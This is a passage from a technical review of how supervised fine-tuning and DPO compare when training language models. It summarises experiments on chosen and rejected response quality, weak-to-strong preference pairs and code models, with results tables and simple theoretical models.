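| With older rejected samples | Model's best samples | Worst from current or initial model | 25.7% |
| Full method | Best from current or temporary model | Worst from current or initial model | 27.9% |

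Most of the improvement over self-rewarding came from the older rejected samples. That fits the analysis of stale samples, which push the policy further from where it started. The rejected responses in the last three rows were also the worst of several, so their average score wasn't zero and the model could learn something from them that it couldn't learn from SFT on the best samples.

SPIN did poorly here, staying below its starting point for the first three rounds and ending close to it after the fourth. The average length of its answers went from 1,324 characters to 1,712, then 1,150, 1,705 and 1,404. Lengths would be expected to alternate like this if each round overshot its target, but one run of four rounds can't establish the cause. Chen and colleagues used different demonstrations and mostly different benchmarks, so the new result doesn't refute theirs, but it shows that SPIN doesn't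 always improve on SFT.

### Real footage against generated video

*RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to video generation, where even the best of a model's own samples may be poor. It fine-tunes CogVideoX-5B, an open video model, on real clips of everyday actions such as eating and walking. Each real clip is the chosen response, and the rejected responses are three videos the model generated from the same caption before training.

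CogVideoX is a diffusion model, which generates video by removing noise step by step. The loss therefore uses prediction errors in place of log-likelihoods. This loss trains the model to predict the real clip better than the reference model does, and to improve less, or even get worse, at predicting videos it generated earlier.

Cheng and colleagues trained an SFT baseline on the real clips alone. In a user study where people ranked the outputs of five models, RealDPO scored 73.3 overall, the model before fine-tuning 65.6 and SFT 58.2. Viewers thus ranked the model's videos lower after SFT on real footage, but higher when training also used the model's own failures as rejected examples.

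Automatic measures showed a much smaller difference. When a video-understanding model scored the same test set, RealDPO got 94.1% to SFT's 92.9% on the quality of human figures, and 91.7% to 90.8% on motion. On a second, public test set, SFT was slightly ahead on motion. Cheng and colleagues argue that automatic judges are bad at detecting unnatural movement, which is a reason to trust the viewers more. However, an SFT run that ends up worse than the model it started from may have had poor settings.

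The rejected videos were never regenerated, so the argument that they cancel out doesn't apply once training has changed the model. But a fixed contrast between real and generated videos can also teach the model the wrong things. Real videos differ from generated ones in lighting, camera shake and compression as well as in how people move, and the loss rewards the model for learning any of the differences.

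## How do the two compare when the chosen responses are good?

SFT on the chosen responses helps most when they are better than what the model already writes. Imitation alone should then bring a large gain, and the choice between SFT and DPO depends on how much the rejected responses add to that gain.

### The 2023 baseline

Rafailov and colleagues tested Preferred-FT, their name for SFT on the chosen responses, on two kinds of real preference data. In the test on summarising Reddit posts, Preferred-FT, DPO and PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) all started from the same SFT checkpoint of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with the reference summaries in the dataset. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of zero. Preferred-FT didn't improve significantly on the SFT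 checkpoint.

DPO also did better than the SFT checkpoint when human raters compared each one's summaries with PPO's. They preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time and the checkpoint's 43% of the time, a gap of 15 points. When GPT-4 judged the same comparisons, the gap was 20 or 22 points, depending on the prompt, so using GPT-4 as the judge may inflate DPO's lead somewhat.

The chosen summaries may not have been good enough for imitation to work. Rafailov and colleagues describe preference pairs as samples from an SFT model, and the better of two samples is usually only a little better than the average one. In the earlier example with two styles of answer, SFT on such data raised the win rate against the original model from 50% to 52%.

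In the dialogue task, which used HH-RLHF, the chosen responses were better relative to the model, because Preferred-FT started from a model that had only been pretrained. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the chosen responses in the test set. DPO was the only method that beat the chosen responses with a reasonable amount of computation. This fits the difference between the two methods' training targets, since even a perfect imitator of the chosen responses would win only 50% of these comparisons at a temperature of 1.

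Sampling 128 answers from the Preferred-FT model and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest did no better than DPO. The Preferred-FT model could therefore write very good answers, but finding them required sampling 128 per question and using a reward model trained on both chosen and rejected responses.

### Better chosen responses or worse rejected ones?

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* separates the effects of the chosen and rejected responses by changing one while holding the other fixed. The starting model was again Tülu 3 8B SFT. A reward model scored responses from several sources, and each prompt had five responses in tiers from best to worst. On UltraFeedback, the tiers' average scores were −0.93, −3.22, −4.18, −4.90 and −8.54.

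Every DPO run in the table used β = 0.1, and the scores are averages over three runs. The continued SFT row comes from the comparison with online DPO, in which continued SFT used the same best responses.

| Chosen | Rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU | IFEval | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 12.7 | 62.1 | 74.3 | 46.8 | 76.8 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 64.8 | 77.4 | 62.2 | 80.4 |
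| Best | Low | 34.5 | 63.4 | 76.9 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 | 63.3 | 76.7 | 59.4 | 80.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 | 62.5 | 76.0 | 58.7 | 79.0 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 | 63.7 | 77.0 | 61.3 | 79.5 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 | 62.1 | 75.8 | 58.0 | 78.6 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 | 61.4 | 76.5 | 56.1 | 79.3 |
| Best | None (continued SFT) | 35.8 | 61.6 | 74.1 | 57.1 | 79.5 |

When the chosen response was the best one, changing the rejected response moved the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score only between 33.6 and 36.5. When the rejected response was the worst one, improving the chosen response raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. That 10.7-point gain came from raising the chosen response's reward model score by 4.0 points, while lowering the rejected response's by 5.3 points added only 2.9. Per point of reward, changing the chosen response had about five times the effect.

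The paper reports no steady trend in scores as the quality of the rejected response changes. This holds on Open Assistant 2, where the scores with the best chosen response were 20.9, 19.2, 19.3 and 19.6 as the rejected response improved. On UltraFeedback, however, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU and IFEval all fell at every step as the rejected response improved. This effect is probably real, though much smaller than the effect of the chosen response.

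A second experiment separates the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses. A better chosen response normally also widens the gap, so a gain could come from either. The experiment uses six datasets built from UltraFeedback, some of which share a set of chosen or rejected responses.

| Average chosen score | Average rejected score | Quality gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
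|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The first two rows have the same chosen responses, and widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses from 1.92 to 3.54 added 1.4 points. In the next two rows, widening it from 1.34 to 4.51 added 0.8. The second and fourth rows have the same rejected responses, and chosen responses that were only 0.58 better added 3.2 points. Pairs of good responses with a small gap are clearly better than pairs of mediocre responses with a large one.

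The paper also reports gains of 4.6 and 3.0 points from a wider gap at "constant" chosen quality. However, the chosen scores differ by 0.58 in one comparison and 1.44 in the other, so part of the gain comes from better chosen responses.

### Does removing the rejected response cost anything?

Every run in these experiments included rejected responses, so the results don't show that DPO works without them. Even if almost any worse answer works as the rejected response, removing it could still change the results a lot.

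The row for continued SFT directly shows the effect of removing the rejected responses, although the paper compares it only with online DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, SFT's score of 35.8 falls within the range of the four DPO runs that used the same chosen responses, so nearly all of the improvement in conversation came from the chosen responses.

By contrast, all four of those DPO runs beat SFT on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA, by up to 3.2, 3.3 and 5.1 points respectively. SFT ended slightly below the starting model on MMLU and IFEval, while DPO ended above it. On Open Assistant 2, the four DPO runs with the best chosen responses scored 62.6 to 62.8 on MMLU, and SFT scored 60.4. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so its standard error is about 0.4 points, and chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gap.

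Online DPO used the same chosen responses as SFT and DPO's lower learning rate, yet its MMLU scores were close to SFT's, at 62.0 on UltraFeedback and 60.6 on Open Assistant 2. So SFT's higher learning rate may not be the reason it lost knowledge, even though larger steps can overwrite more of what a model already knows. Online DPO differed from the ordinary DPO runs mainly in its rejected responses, which came from the model being trained, so their effects should largely cancel out. This suggests that the fixed rejected responses in ordinary DPO helped, at least on benchmarks other than AlpacaEval 2. The MMLU scores are also stronger evidence than the similar AlpacaEval 2 scores for the theorem that online DPO with fixed chosen responses behaves like SFT.

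The quality of the chosen responses still matters most for a developer with a limited budget. SFT on the best responses scored 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 30.9 for DPO with the second-best responses and the worst rejected ones. However, that DPO run scored higher on MMLU, IFEval and TruthfulQA.

### When the choice of rejected response matters more

The source of a rejected response can matter more than its quality. In another experiment from *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, the starting model wrote eight responses to some of the prompts, and the highest-scoring one went into the training pair. Doing this for 10% of the UltraFeedback prompts raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5 to 39.4, a larger difference than any that came from changing the quality tier of the rejected responses.

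According to the paper, the chosen responses stayed the same and only the rejected ones changed. But its printed algorithm makes the model's own response the chosen one whenever it scores higher than the original. Some of the gain could therefore come from better chosen responses, though at most 10% of the pairs could have changed this way.

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that the rejected response mattered much more when the model wrote both responses in the pair. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote 200 responses per prompt, and a reward model scored them. For each prompt, they picked seven responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that prompt's scores. They then used DPO to train each model separately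 on each of the 21 possible pairings, which produced 84 trained models.

The best results generally came from pairing a rejected response at μ − 2σ with a chosen response at μ + 2σ or higher. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the pair at μ + 2σ and μ − 2σ gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than the usual pair of highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Moving the rejected response up to μ + σ, with the same chosen response, cut the win rate by about 13.5 points to 34.6%, compared with a range of 2.9 points in the UltraFeedback experiment.

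Two differences in the set-ups explain much of this contrast. In the UltraFeedback experiment, the chosen responses came mostly from other models, so the model could learn a great deal just by imitating them. Xiao and colleagues used the model's own responses. The average SFT gradient on a model's own samples is zero, so the model can learn only what distinguishes the good samples from the rest, and this is harder to learn when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one.

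The pairs also cover different ranges of quality. Xiao and colleagues included pairs with almost equal scores, while even the closest tiers used with the best chosen response differed by 2.3 points on average. At the low end, if the scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 responses lies on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, compared with 1.2 for the lowest of five. A "worst" tier picked from a handful of responses is therefore much less extreme, and the two studies don't contradict each other about very bad responses.

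Such outliers may be too easy to reject. Xiao and colleagues found that training on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, and they suspect overfitting. Another possible reason is that DPO gives a pair less weight as the margin between its responses grows. If the model can separate garbled text from a good answer after a few steps, the pair soon stops contributing.

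The figure of two standard deviations is approximate. For practical use, the same study recommends the lowest-scoring of five random samples as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, though under a normal distribution that response would score μ − 2σ or lower for only about 11% of prompts. Even so, when the rejected response was chosen this way, taking the chosen response from a larger pool improved the models up to a point. With the usual highest-and-lowest pairs, going from 5 samples to 200 brought no consistent improvement and often made results worse.

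Neither experiment shows how much SFT on the best of 200 samples would have achieved, because all 84 models had rejected responses in their training data.

### When good chosen responses make DPO worse

DPO can also damage a model when the chosen responses come from a much stronger model. For each UltraFeedback prompt, Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, took one response from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct. They labelled the same pairs in two ways. In one dataset, a reward model picked the better response, which was Gemma's in about 70% of pairs. In the other, Gemma's response was always chosen. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates for two models after DPO, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

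| Training data | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 14.2% | 12.6% |
| Gemma and Mistral, reward model picks | 20.0% | 14.1% |
| Gemma always chosen, Mistral always rejected | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Best and worst of five Gemma responses | 24.6% | 15.9% |
| Best and worst of the model's own five responses | 22.8% | 22.4% |

Training Llama 3.2 1B with the stronger model's response always chosen made it worse, partly because about 30% of the labels differed from the reward model's. The responses also differed consistently in style. For example, Gemma used more emojis, and the trained models picked up such traits.

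DPO's target can exaggerate a harmless difference in style until it becomes serious. Suppose 30% of the stronger model's answers contain emojis, against 10% for both the weaker model and the reference model. SFT on the stronger model's answers aims for 30%. At β = 0.1, DPO's target would put emojis in practically every answer, because it raises the ratio between the stronger and weaker models' distributions to the tenth power. If the difference were in accuracy instead, this exaggeration would be welcome.

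Chosen-only training might therefore have been safer on these pairs, but Huang and Goyal didn't test it. Their remedy is to choose pairs with a large quality gap and few other differences. They divide a measure of the gap by the distance between the two responses. This distance combines the number of token edits with the difference in log-likelihood under the reference model. Across their training sets, the ratio correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the quality gap alone.

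The Olmo 3 team also paired responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one, but both models belonged to the Qwen 3 family. Their paired responses presumably differed more in quality and less in style, which may be why the recipe worked for them.

### A small model on two tasks

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, compared SFT, DPO and the two in sequence on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. The first task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. There were about 283,000 training examples, each with the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect label as the rejected one.

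| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

Feng and Yang ran each setting once and don't treat the differences as statistically significant. The development set has 40,430 examples, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.15 points. The gain from adding DPO after SFT is barely larger than this error.

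They explain the near tie by the similarity between the preference signal and the supervised one. With two labels, the similarity is almost complete. Let $d$ be the logit of the correct label minus that of the incorrect one. The probability of the correct label is then $\sigma(d)$, and the difference between the two log-probabilities is $d$. Their DPO loss has no reference model, so the two losses are

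$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\sigma(d),\qquad\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta d)$$

When there are only two possible labels, the incorrect label's probability is always one minus the correct label's, so the rejected response contains no extra information. At β = 1, DPO and fine-tuning on only the chosen responses have the same loss. At β = 0.2, the value used in this comparison, DPO is ordinary classification with the logits divided by five. The result doesn't carry over to long answers, where lowering the probability of one bad response leaves countless others.

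The second task, continuing Shakespeare's sonnets, does have a real contrast between the chosen response, which was Shakespeare's text, and the rejected one, which was a continuation by the model. After SFT on 131 poems, DPO on 97 pairs raised chrF, a measure of overlap with the original text, by 0.19, to 41.94. That gain is smaller than the standard deviation between random seeds, which was 0.28. Expanding a smaller set of 65 prompts to 325 pairs, with several rejected continuations for each prompt, brought no gain. The experiment used too little data to support much of a conclusion about either loss.

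### How evenly matched are these comparisons?

None of these comparisons combines the same data and number of steps for both losses with an equal search for good settings. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* comes closest, with the same chosen responses, the same batch size and three runs per method. But it used only one learning rate for each loss, and SFT's was a fifth of the smaller rate that Wang, Cheng and colleagues used for Llama-3 8B. A search might have improved SFT's scores on AlpacaEval 2 or reduced its losses on the other benchmarks.

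Feng and Yang trained SFT and DPO for ten epochs each on the same examples, but they tried three learning rates and three values of β for DPO and didn't run a similar search for SFT. In the dialogue experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO started from the Preferred-FT model, so it had more training in total. They also write that they barely tuned β, which may have worsened DPO's results.

A DPO step also takes more computation than an SFT step. With the compute of one DPO run, SFT could make at least twice as many passes over its data or train on twice as many prompts. When chosen responses are plentiful, comparing the two methods at equal compute would be more useful to a developer than comparing them at equal steps.

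### Why one recent training report uses both

Developers can also use the two losses for different purposes. *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bilibili, a Chinese video company, trained a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model. The company used a reward model and other filters to reduce more than ten million instruction-response pairs to fewer than 100,000 for SFT. It then ran one epoch of DPO (β = 0.1) on over 100,000 preference pairs to improve writing, instruction following and safety. The report appeared in July 2026, but the models it compares against date from 2024 or earlier, so it may describe somewhat older practice.

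For writing, they argue that a prompt rarely has one best answer, so the model should learn what makes one answer better than another instead of copying a single text. For instructions and safety, they argue that contrasting a chosen response with a rejected one shows the model where a limit lies. They cite length control as a success. A 95-word answer satisfies a 100-word limit, but on its own it doesn't show the model that 130 words would have been wrong.

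The argument about writing is weaker against SFT on several good answers per prompt, because that also avoids training toward a single target. Li and colleagues had the data to try this, since they sampled responses from their model and scored them with a reward model. But they compare DPO only with the SFT model it started from, using just over 300 of their own prompts and scoring the responses out of 3.

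| Category | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 2.469 | 2.593 |
| Open-ended questions | 2.695 | 2.735 |
| Instruction following | 2.143 | 2.178 |
| Maths and reasoning | 1.951 | 1.963 |
| Knowledge | 2.218 | 2.123 |

Writing improved most, as the researchers expected. They describe knowledge as essentially unchanged, but it fell by more than twice as much as instruction following rose. With only about 60 prompts per category, both of these smaller changes could be noise.

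Li and colleagues' safety data show that a well-written chosen response isn't always a good one to train on. They first used human-written refusals as the chosen responses and the SFT model's own answers to unsafe requests as the rejected ones. The human-written refusals were very unlikely under the SFT model, and training on them made the model refuse too often and lose other abilities. They got better results by instructing the SFT model to refuse and using its own refusals as the chosen responses. SFT on the human-written refusals might have caused similar problems, because unlikely text tends to produce large gradients whether or not the loss includes a rejected response.

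## What happens when the chosen responses are no better than the model being trained?

If the chosen responses are worse than what a model already writes, imitating them should make the model worse. A preference pair still shows which of two poor responses is better, and a model trained with DPO can learn from that difference. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the quality gap within a pair, which they call the delta, can improve a model even when SFT on the chosen response would harm it.

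### The same weak pairs, with two losses

To get weak data, they removed all UltraFeedback responses by models that scored above 1100 on Chatbot Arena, which rates models from users' votes. The strongest model left was Vicuna-33B, at 1091. The two models they trained, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, score 1103 and 1176. The table shows the average over eight benchmarks and the scores on three of them.

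| Model | Average of eight | MMLU | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, start | 57.8 | 62.9 | 76.5 | 18.7 |
| SFT on the chosen | 54.0 | 61.8 | 68.0 | 12.3 |
| DPO | 59.0 | 64.0 | 76.2 | 22.4 |
| Llama 8B, start | 63.9 | 71.8 | 78.2 | 24.9 |
| SFT on the chosen | 56.1 | 65.7 | 59.9 | 8.9 |
| DPO | 64.5 | 72.0 | 81.1 | 26.3 |

SFT lowered the 8B model's average score across these eight benchmarks by 7.8 points, while DPO on the same pairs raised it by 0.6. The average has a standard error of roughly half a point, so the drop from SFT is too large to be chance, but the gain from DPO could be chance. The comparison is fairer than most because both methods were tuned, SFT over three learning rates and one or two epochs, and DPO over four learning rates and two values of β.

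### Three bold sections over two

In a second experiment, Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response, which they could control exactly. When asked to include headings, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 on average. Geng and colleagues then trained the model on responses with fixed numbers of headings.

| Training | Chosen | Rejected | Headings after training |
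|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with three headings reduced the number of headings the model wrote, because it usually wrote more than three. DPO with three-heading responses chosen over two-heading ones raised the number far above any in the data. Reversing the pairs lowered it, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it, so the increase came from the difference in headings within each pair and not from DPO in general.

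A simple model shows why DPO went so far. Suppose the number of headings $k$ follows a Poisson distribution with mean 5.9, and training can change only a single number $c$, the strength of the policy's taste for headings:

$$\pi_c(k)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(k)\,e^{ck}$$

The new distribution is also Poisson, with mean $5.9\,e^c$. The SFT loss on three-heading responses is lowest at $c=-0.68$, where this mean equals 3. For DPO, the log-ratios of a chosen response with three headings and a rejected one with two differ by $c$, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, which falls as $c$ grows and has no minimum. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had 30 headings and the rejected one had 29.

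An average of 81 headings corresponds to $c=2.62$. With β = 0.1, DPO's sigmoid factor at that point is still 0.43, only slightly below its starting value of 0.5, so training would keep increasing the number of headings.

The experiment therefore demonstrates both extrapolation and its danger. The model improved greatly by the experiment's definition of quality, but it had learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. A pair of responses with three and two headings does not indicate that ten would be too many.

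SFT on responses with nine headings also overshot, to an average of 24.6 headings, which the simple model doesn't predict. A few responses that kept adding headings could raise the average that much.

### The model's own answers over a weaker model's

UltraFeedback's weak responses might still have been better than Llama's on some prompts. To rule this out, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself write the chosen responses to 50,000 prompts and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write the rejected ones. Both models always picked the most likely next token, so each chosen response was exactly what the 8B model would normally answer.

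DPO raised the eight-benchmark average from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the model's own answers lowered it to 62.7. Under DPO, scores rose on seven of the eight benchmarks, all by small amounts. The gain is in the predicted direction, but 0.4 points is too little to establish on its own that a model can improve by preferring its own answers.

### Matching a far more expensive dataset

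The larger test started from Tülu 3 8B SFT. The Tülu 3 team had built preference data for this checkpoint using responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in its family. They always treated the larger model's response as the better one, without comparing the two.

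The second column below gives the chosen generator's own average on the 11 benchmarks. The other columns give the trained model's scores.

| Preference data | Chosen generator | Average of 11 | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | | 57.2 | 76.0 | 12.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 81.5 | 24.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 83.4 | 36.1 |
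| Original Tülu 3 data | | 63.0 | 84.2 | 32.8 |

The best small-model dataset matched the original and took about 6% as much computation to generate. Data from the same two Qwen models also matched the original preference data when used to train OLMo-2-7B-SFT, another open checkpoint, with an average score of 55.0 against 54.8.

Qwen 2.5 3B is weak only on average, however. It scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the student scores 31.2, so its chosen responses on maths were often much better than the student's. The two weaker generators give clearer evidence because both score below the student's 76.0 on GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B with 75.7 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 66.2. DPO on their responses still raised the student's score to 81.5 and 79.8, respectively.

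Model size was a good substitute for a judge. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based labels on 80.5% of the pairs in the best dataset. Training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave a slightly lower average, 62.9.

But a larger model isn't better at everything. On a test of resistance to "Do Anything Now" prompts, which are written to make a model ignore its safety training, Qwen 2.5 3B scores 49.0 and the 1.5B version 77.7. After training with the 3B model's responses as chosen and the 1.5B model's as rejected, the student's score fell from 87.7 to 62.3. Geng and colleagues suspect that it fell because the chosen responses were worse than the rejected ones in this respect. That can't be the only cause, because training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 68.7.

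### How good does the chosen response need to be?

They also built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B, and had GPT-4o score samples of the responses on a scale of 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected scores grew to about 0.55, then levelled off.

SFT on the larger model's responses helped only when that model was stronger than the student, and it helped more the stronger the model was. DPO improved the student even when the model that wrote the chosen responses was no stronger than the student. DPO's best result with 3B responses beat SFT on 72B responses. The student had already been through SFT on strong data, so more SFT may have had little to add.

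Chosen responses do seem to need some minimum quality. Responses from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averages 11.4 points below the student, helped less than their quality gap over the rejected responses would predict. Only one chosen generator was this weak, so the threshold is uncertain. The comparison may also have put Qwen 1.5B at a disadvantage, because it used each chosen generator's best result over all available rejected sources. Qwen 1.5B had only one such source, while the 72B model had six.

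Training with DPO on two datasets made the student worse. The datasets paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from the 32B and 14B models. The likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses fell during training, so DPO was pushing the student away from answers better than its own. SFT on the 72B responses alone improved the student.

### A theorem about two weak teachers

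Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler learner. Inputs are random vectors $x$ with $d$ components, and the correct label depends on which side of a plane $x$ lies on. Each classifier is represented by a vector, and the perfect classifier by a unit vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to that plane. A classifier's accuracy depends only on its angle to $\theta^*$. An angle of 36° gives 80% accuracy, 54° gives 70% and 72° gives 60%.

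A student $\theta_0$ learns from two teachers, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$, where $\theta_c is more accurate. For each input, $\theta_c$'s label $y_c$ is the chosen response and $\theta_r$'s label $y_r$ is the rejected one.

1. The loss is $\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)$, which is DPO without its changing weight or reference model. A gradient step moves the student along $(y_c-y_r)\,x$. If the teachers agree, the step is zero.
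2. Averaged over all inputs, the steps point along $v=\hat\theta_c-\hat\theta_r$, where the hats mean that each vector has length one.
3. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the three classifiers' angles to $\theta^*$. The part of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$. This is positive whenever the chosen teacher is more accurate, however bad both teachers are.
4. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. These do harm if they line up with the student's own errors, but in a space with many dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular.

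The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,(e_0\cdot e_v)$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's unit vector and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. For an 80% student with teachers at 70% and 60%, the left side is 0.096. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs satisfy the condition.

The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all the errors in this example are perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2% at most. Moving about twice as far along $v$ as the peak cancels the gain, and continuing indefinitely lowers accuracy to 57%, below both teachers. As with the bold headings, moving in this direction helps at first but has no natural stopping point.

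The theorem also doesn't explain why SFT hurt the Llama models. SFT on the 70% teacher's labels gradually turns the student towards that teacher. In the same example, stopping at the best point gives 81.8%, a larger gain than training on the pair gives, because a combination of two classifiers with unrelated errors does better than either one alone.

Training on the pair has a clear advantage over SFT when the teachers are worse than chance. With teachers at 45% and 40%, SFT moves the student away from $\theta^*$, while $v$ still points towards it. The pair also has an advantage when both teachers make the same errors, since shared errors cancel in the subtraction. The second case is probably closer to weak language models, which may have many faults in common. SFT teaches the student these shared faults, whereas DPO ignores them because they appear in both responses.

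### Weak reasoning traces

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on long step-by-step solutions to maths problems. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, which got worse after one epoch of SFT on solutions from the weaker s1-7B and better after SFT on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

DPO gave similar improvements with the DeepSeek-R1 pairs and the weak pairs. The DeepSeek-R1 pairs contrasted verified correct solutions with incorrect ones. In the weak pairs, s1-7B's solutions were the chosen responses and s1-3B's were the rejected ones, with no check of the answers.

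Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the source of rejected responses and generated the chosen responses with increasingly strong models, up to Nemotron-49B. Maths scores hardly changed, but scores in science and coding, which weren't in the training data, rose steadily. They attribute the rise to the wider gap between chosen and rejected responses. But stronger models also write better chosen responses, and the experiment can't separate the two causes.

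Another test varied whether the final answers in the chosen and rejected solutions were correct. Nemotron-4B generated both solutions in each pair, for 3,500 problems. Training on pairs with a correct chosen solution and an incorrect rejected one raised average maths accuracy from about 71.1% to 73.0%. Accuracy rose even when the chosen solution was incorrect and the rejected one was correct. The smallest gain, to 71.9%, came from pairs in which both were incorrect.

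Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than the final answer. In support of this, training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps in reasoning quality worked as well as training on all 16,500. The hypothesis still doesn't easily explain why models improved when incorrect solutions were chosen over correct ones, because reversed pairs made the models worse in both of Geng's controls. Either the incorrect solutions were better reasoned in some other way, or DPO on these pairs helps a little whichever response counts as chosen. Training on pairs whose chosen response is picked at random would distinguish the two explanations.

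### A weaker source for the rejected response

A developer with strong chosen responses can also widen the quality gap by using worse rejected responses. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) held the chosen responses fixed and changed only the source of the rejected ones. They first trained Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes on programming problems, using SFT on GPT-4o solutions that had passed automatic tests. They then trained the models on 24,248 new problems, using either more SFT on GPT-4o's solutions or DPO with those solutions as the chosen responses and failed solutions from various models as the rejected ones.

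The table gives the percentage of held-out problems solved. The first number in each cell is for random sampling at temperature 0.6, and the second is for greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

| Student | More SFT | DPO against own failures | DPO against a smaller model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 56.3 / 59.6 | 52.7 / 58.6 | 58.5 / 60.5 |
| 14B | 60.9 / 62.5 | 58.2 / 63.3 | 62.6 / 64.3 |
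| 32B | 64.5 / 66.0 | 63.1 / 65.8 | 65.5 / 66.9 |
| 72B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 65.1 / 68.0 | 67.5 / 68.3 |

The last column uses the smaller Qwen model with the best sampled score for each student. With random sampling, all 18 combinations of student and smaller Qwen source outperformed further SFT. DPO with the student's own failures as rejected responses did worse than SFT at the three smaller sizes, so a bad choice of rejected responses can be worse than using none. Running the smaller models cost an estimated 0.9% to 50% as much as using the student's original version.

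Part of the smaller models' advantage comes from the decoding method. Their failures beat the student's own by 2.4 to 5.8 points with random sampling, but by only 0.3 to 1.9 with greedy decoding. Lowering the probability of text that the student often writes probably spreads its probability over many alternatives, which makes random samples less reliable, whereas lowering the probability of unlikely text tends to concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, as in the squeezing effect. In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues chose among several failures from the same smaller model and got better results with the less likely ones.

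They also replaced the failed solutions with gibberish of the same length. For the three larger students, this did about as well as more SFT. Failed solutions to other problems did better than gibberish at every size (62.0% against 60.9% for the 14B student), and still did slightly better when their code tokens were shuffled. So part of the benefit doesn't depend on showing the model a mistake on the same problem. Using failed solutions to the same problem added at most another 1.2 points, and nothing for the 7B student.

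### When DPO learns to tell the two generators apart

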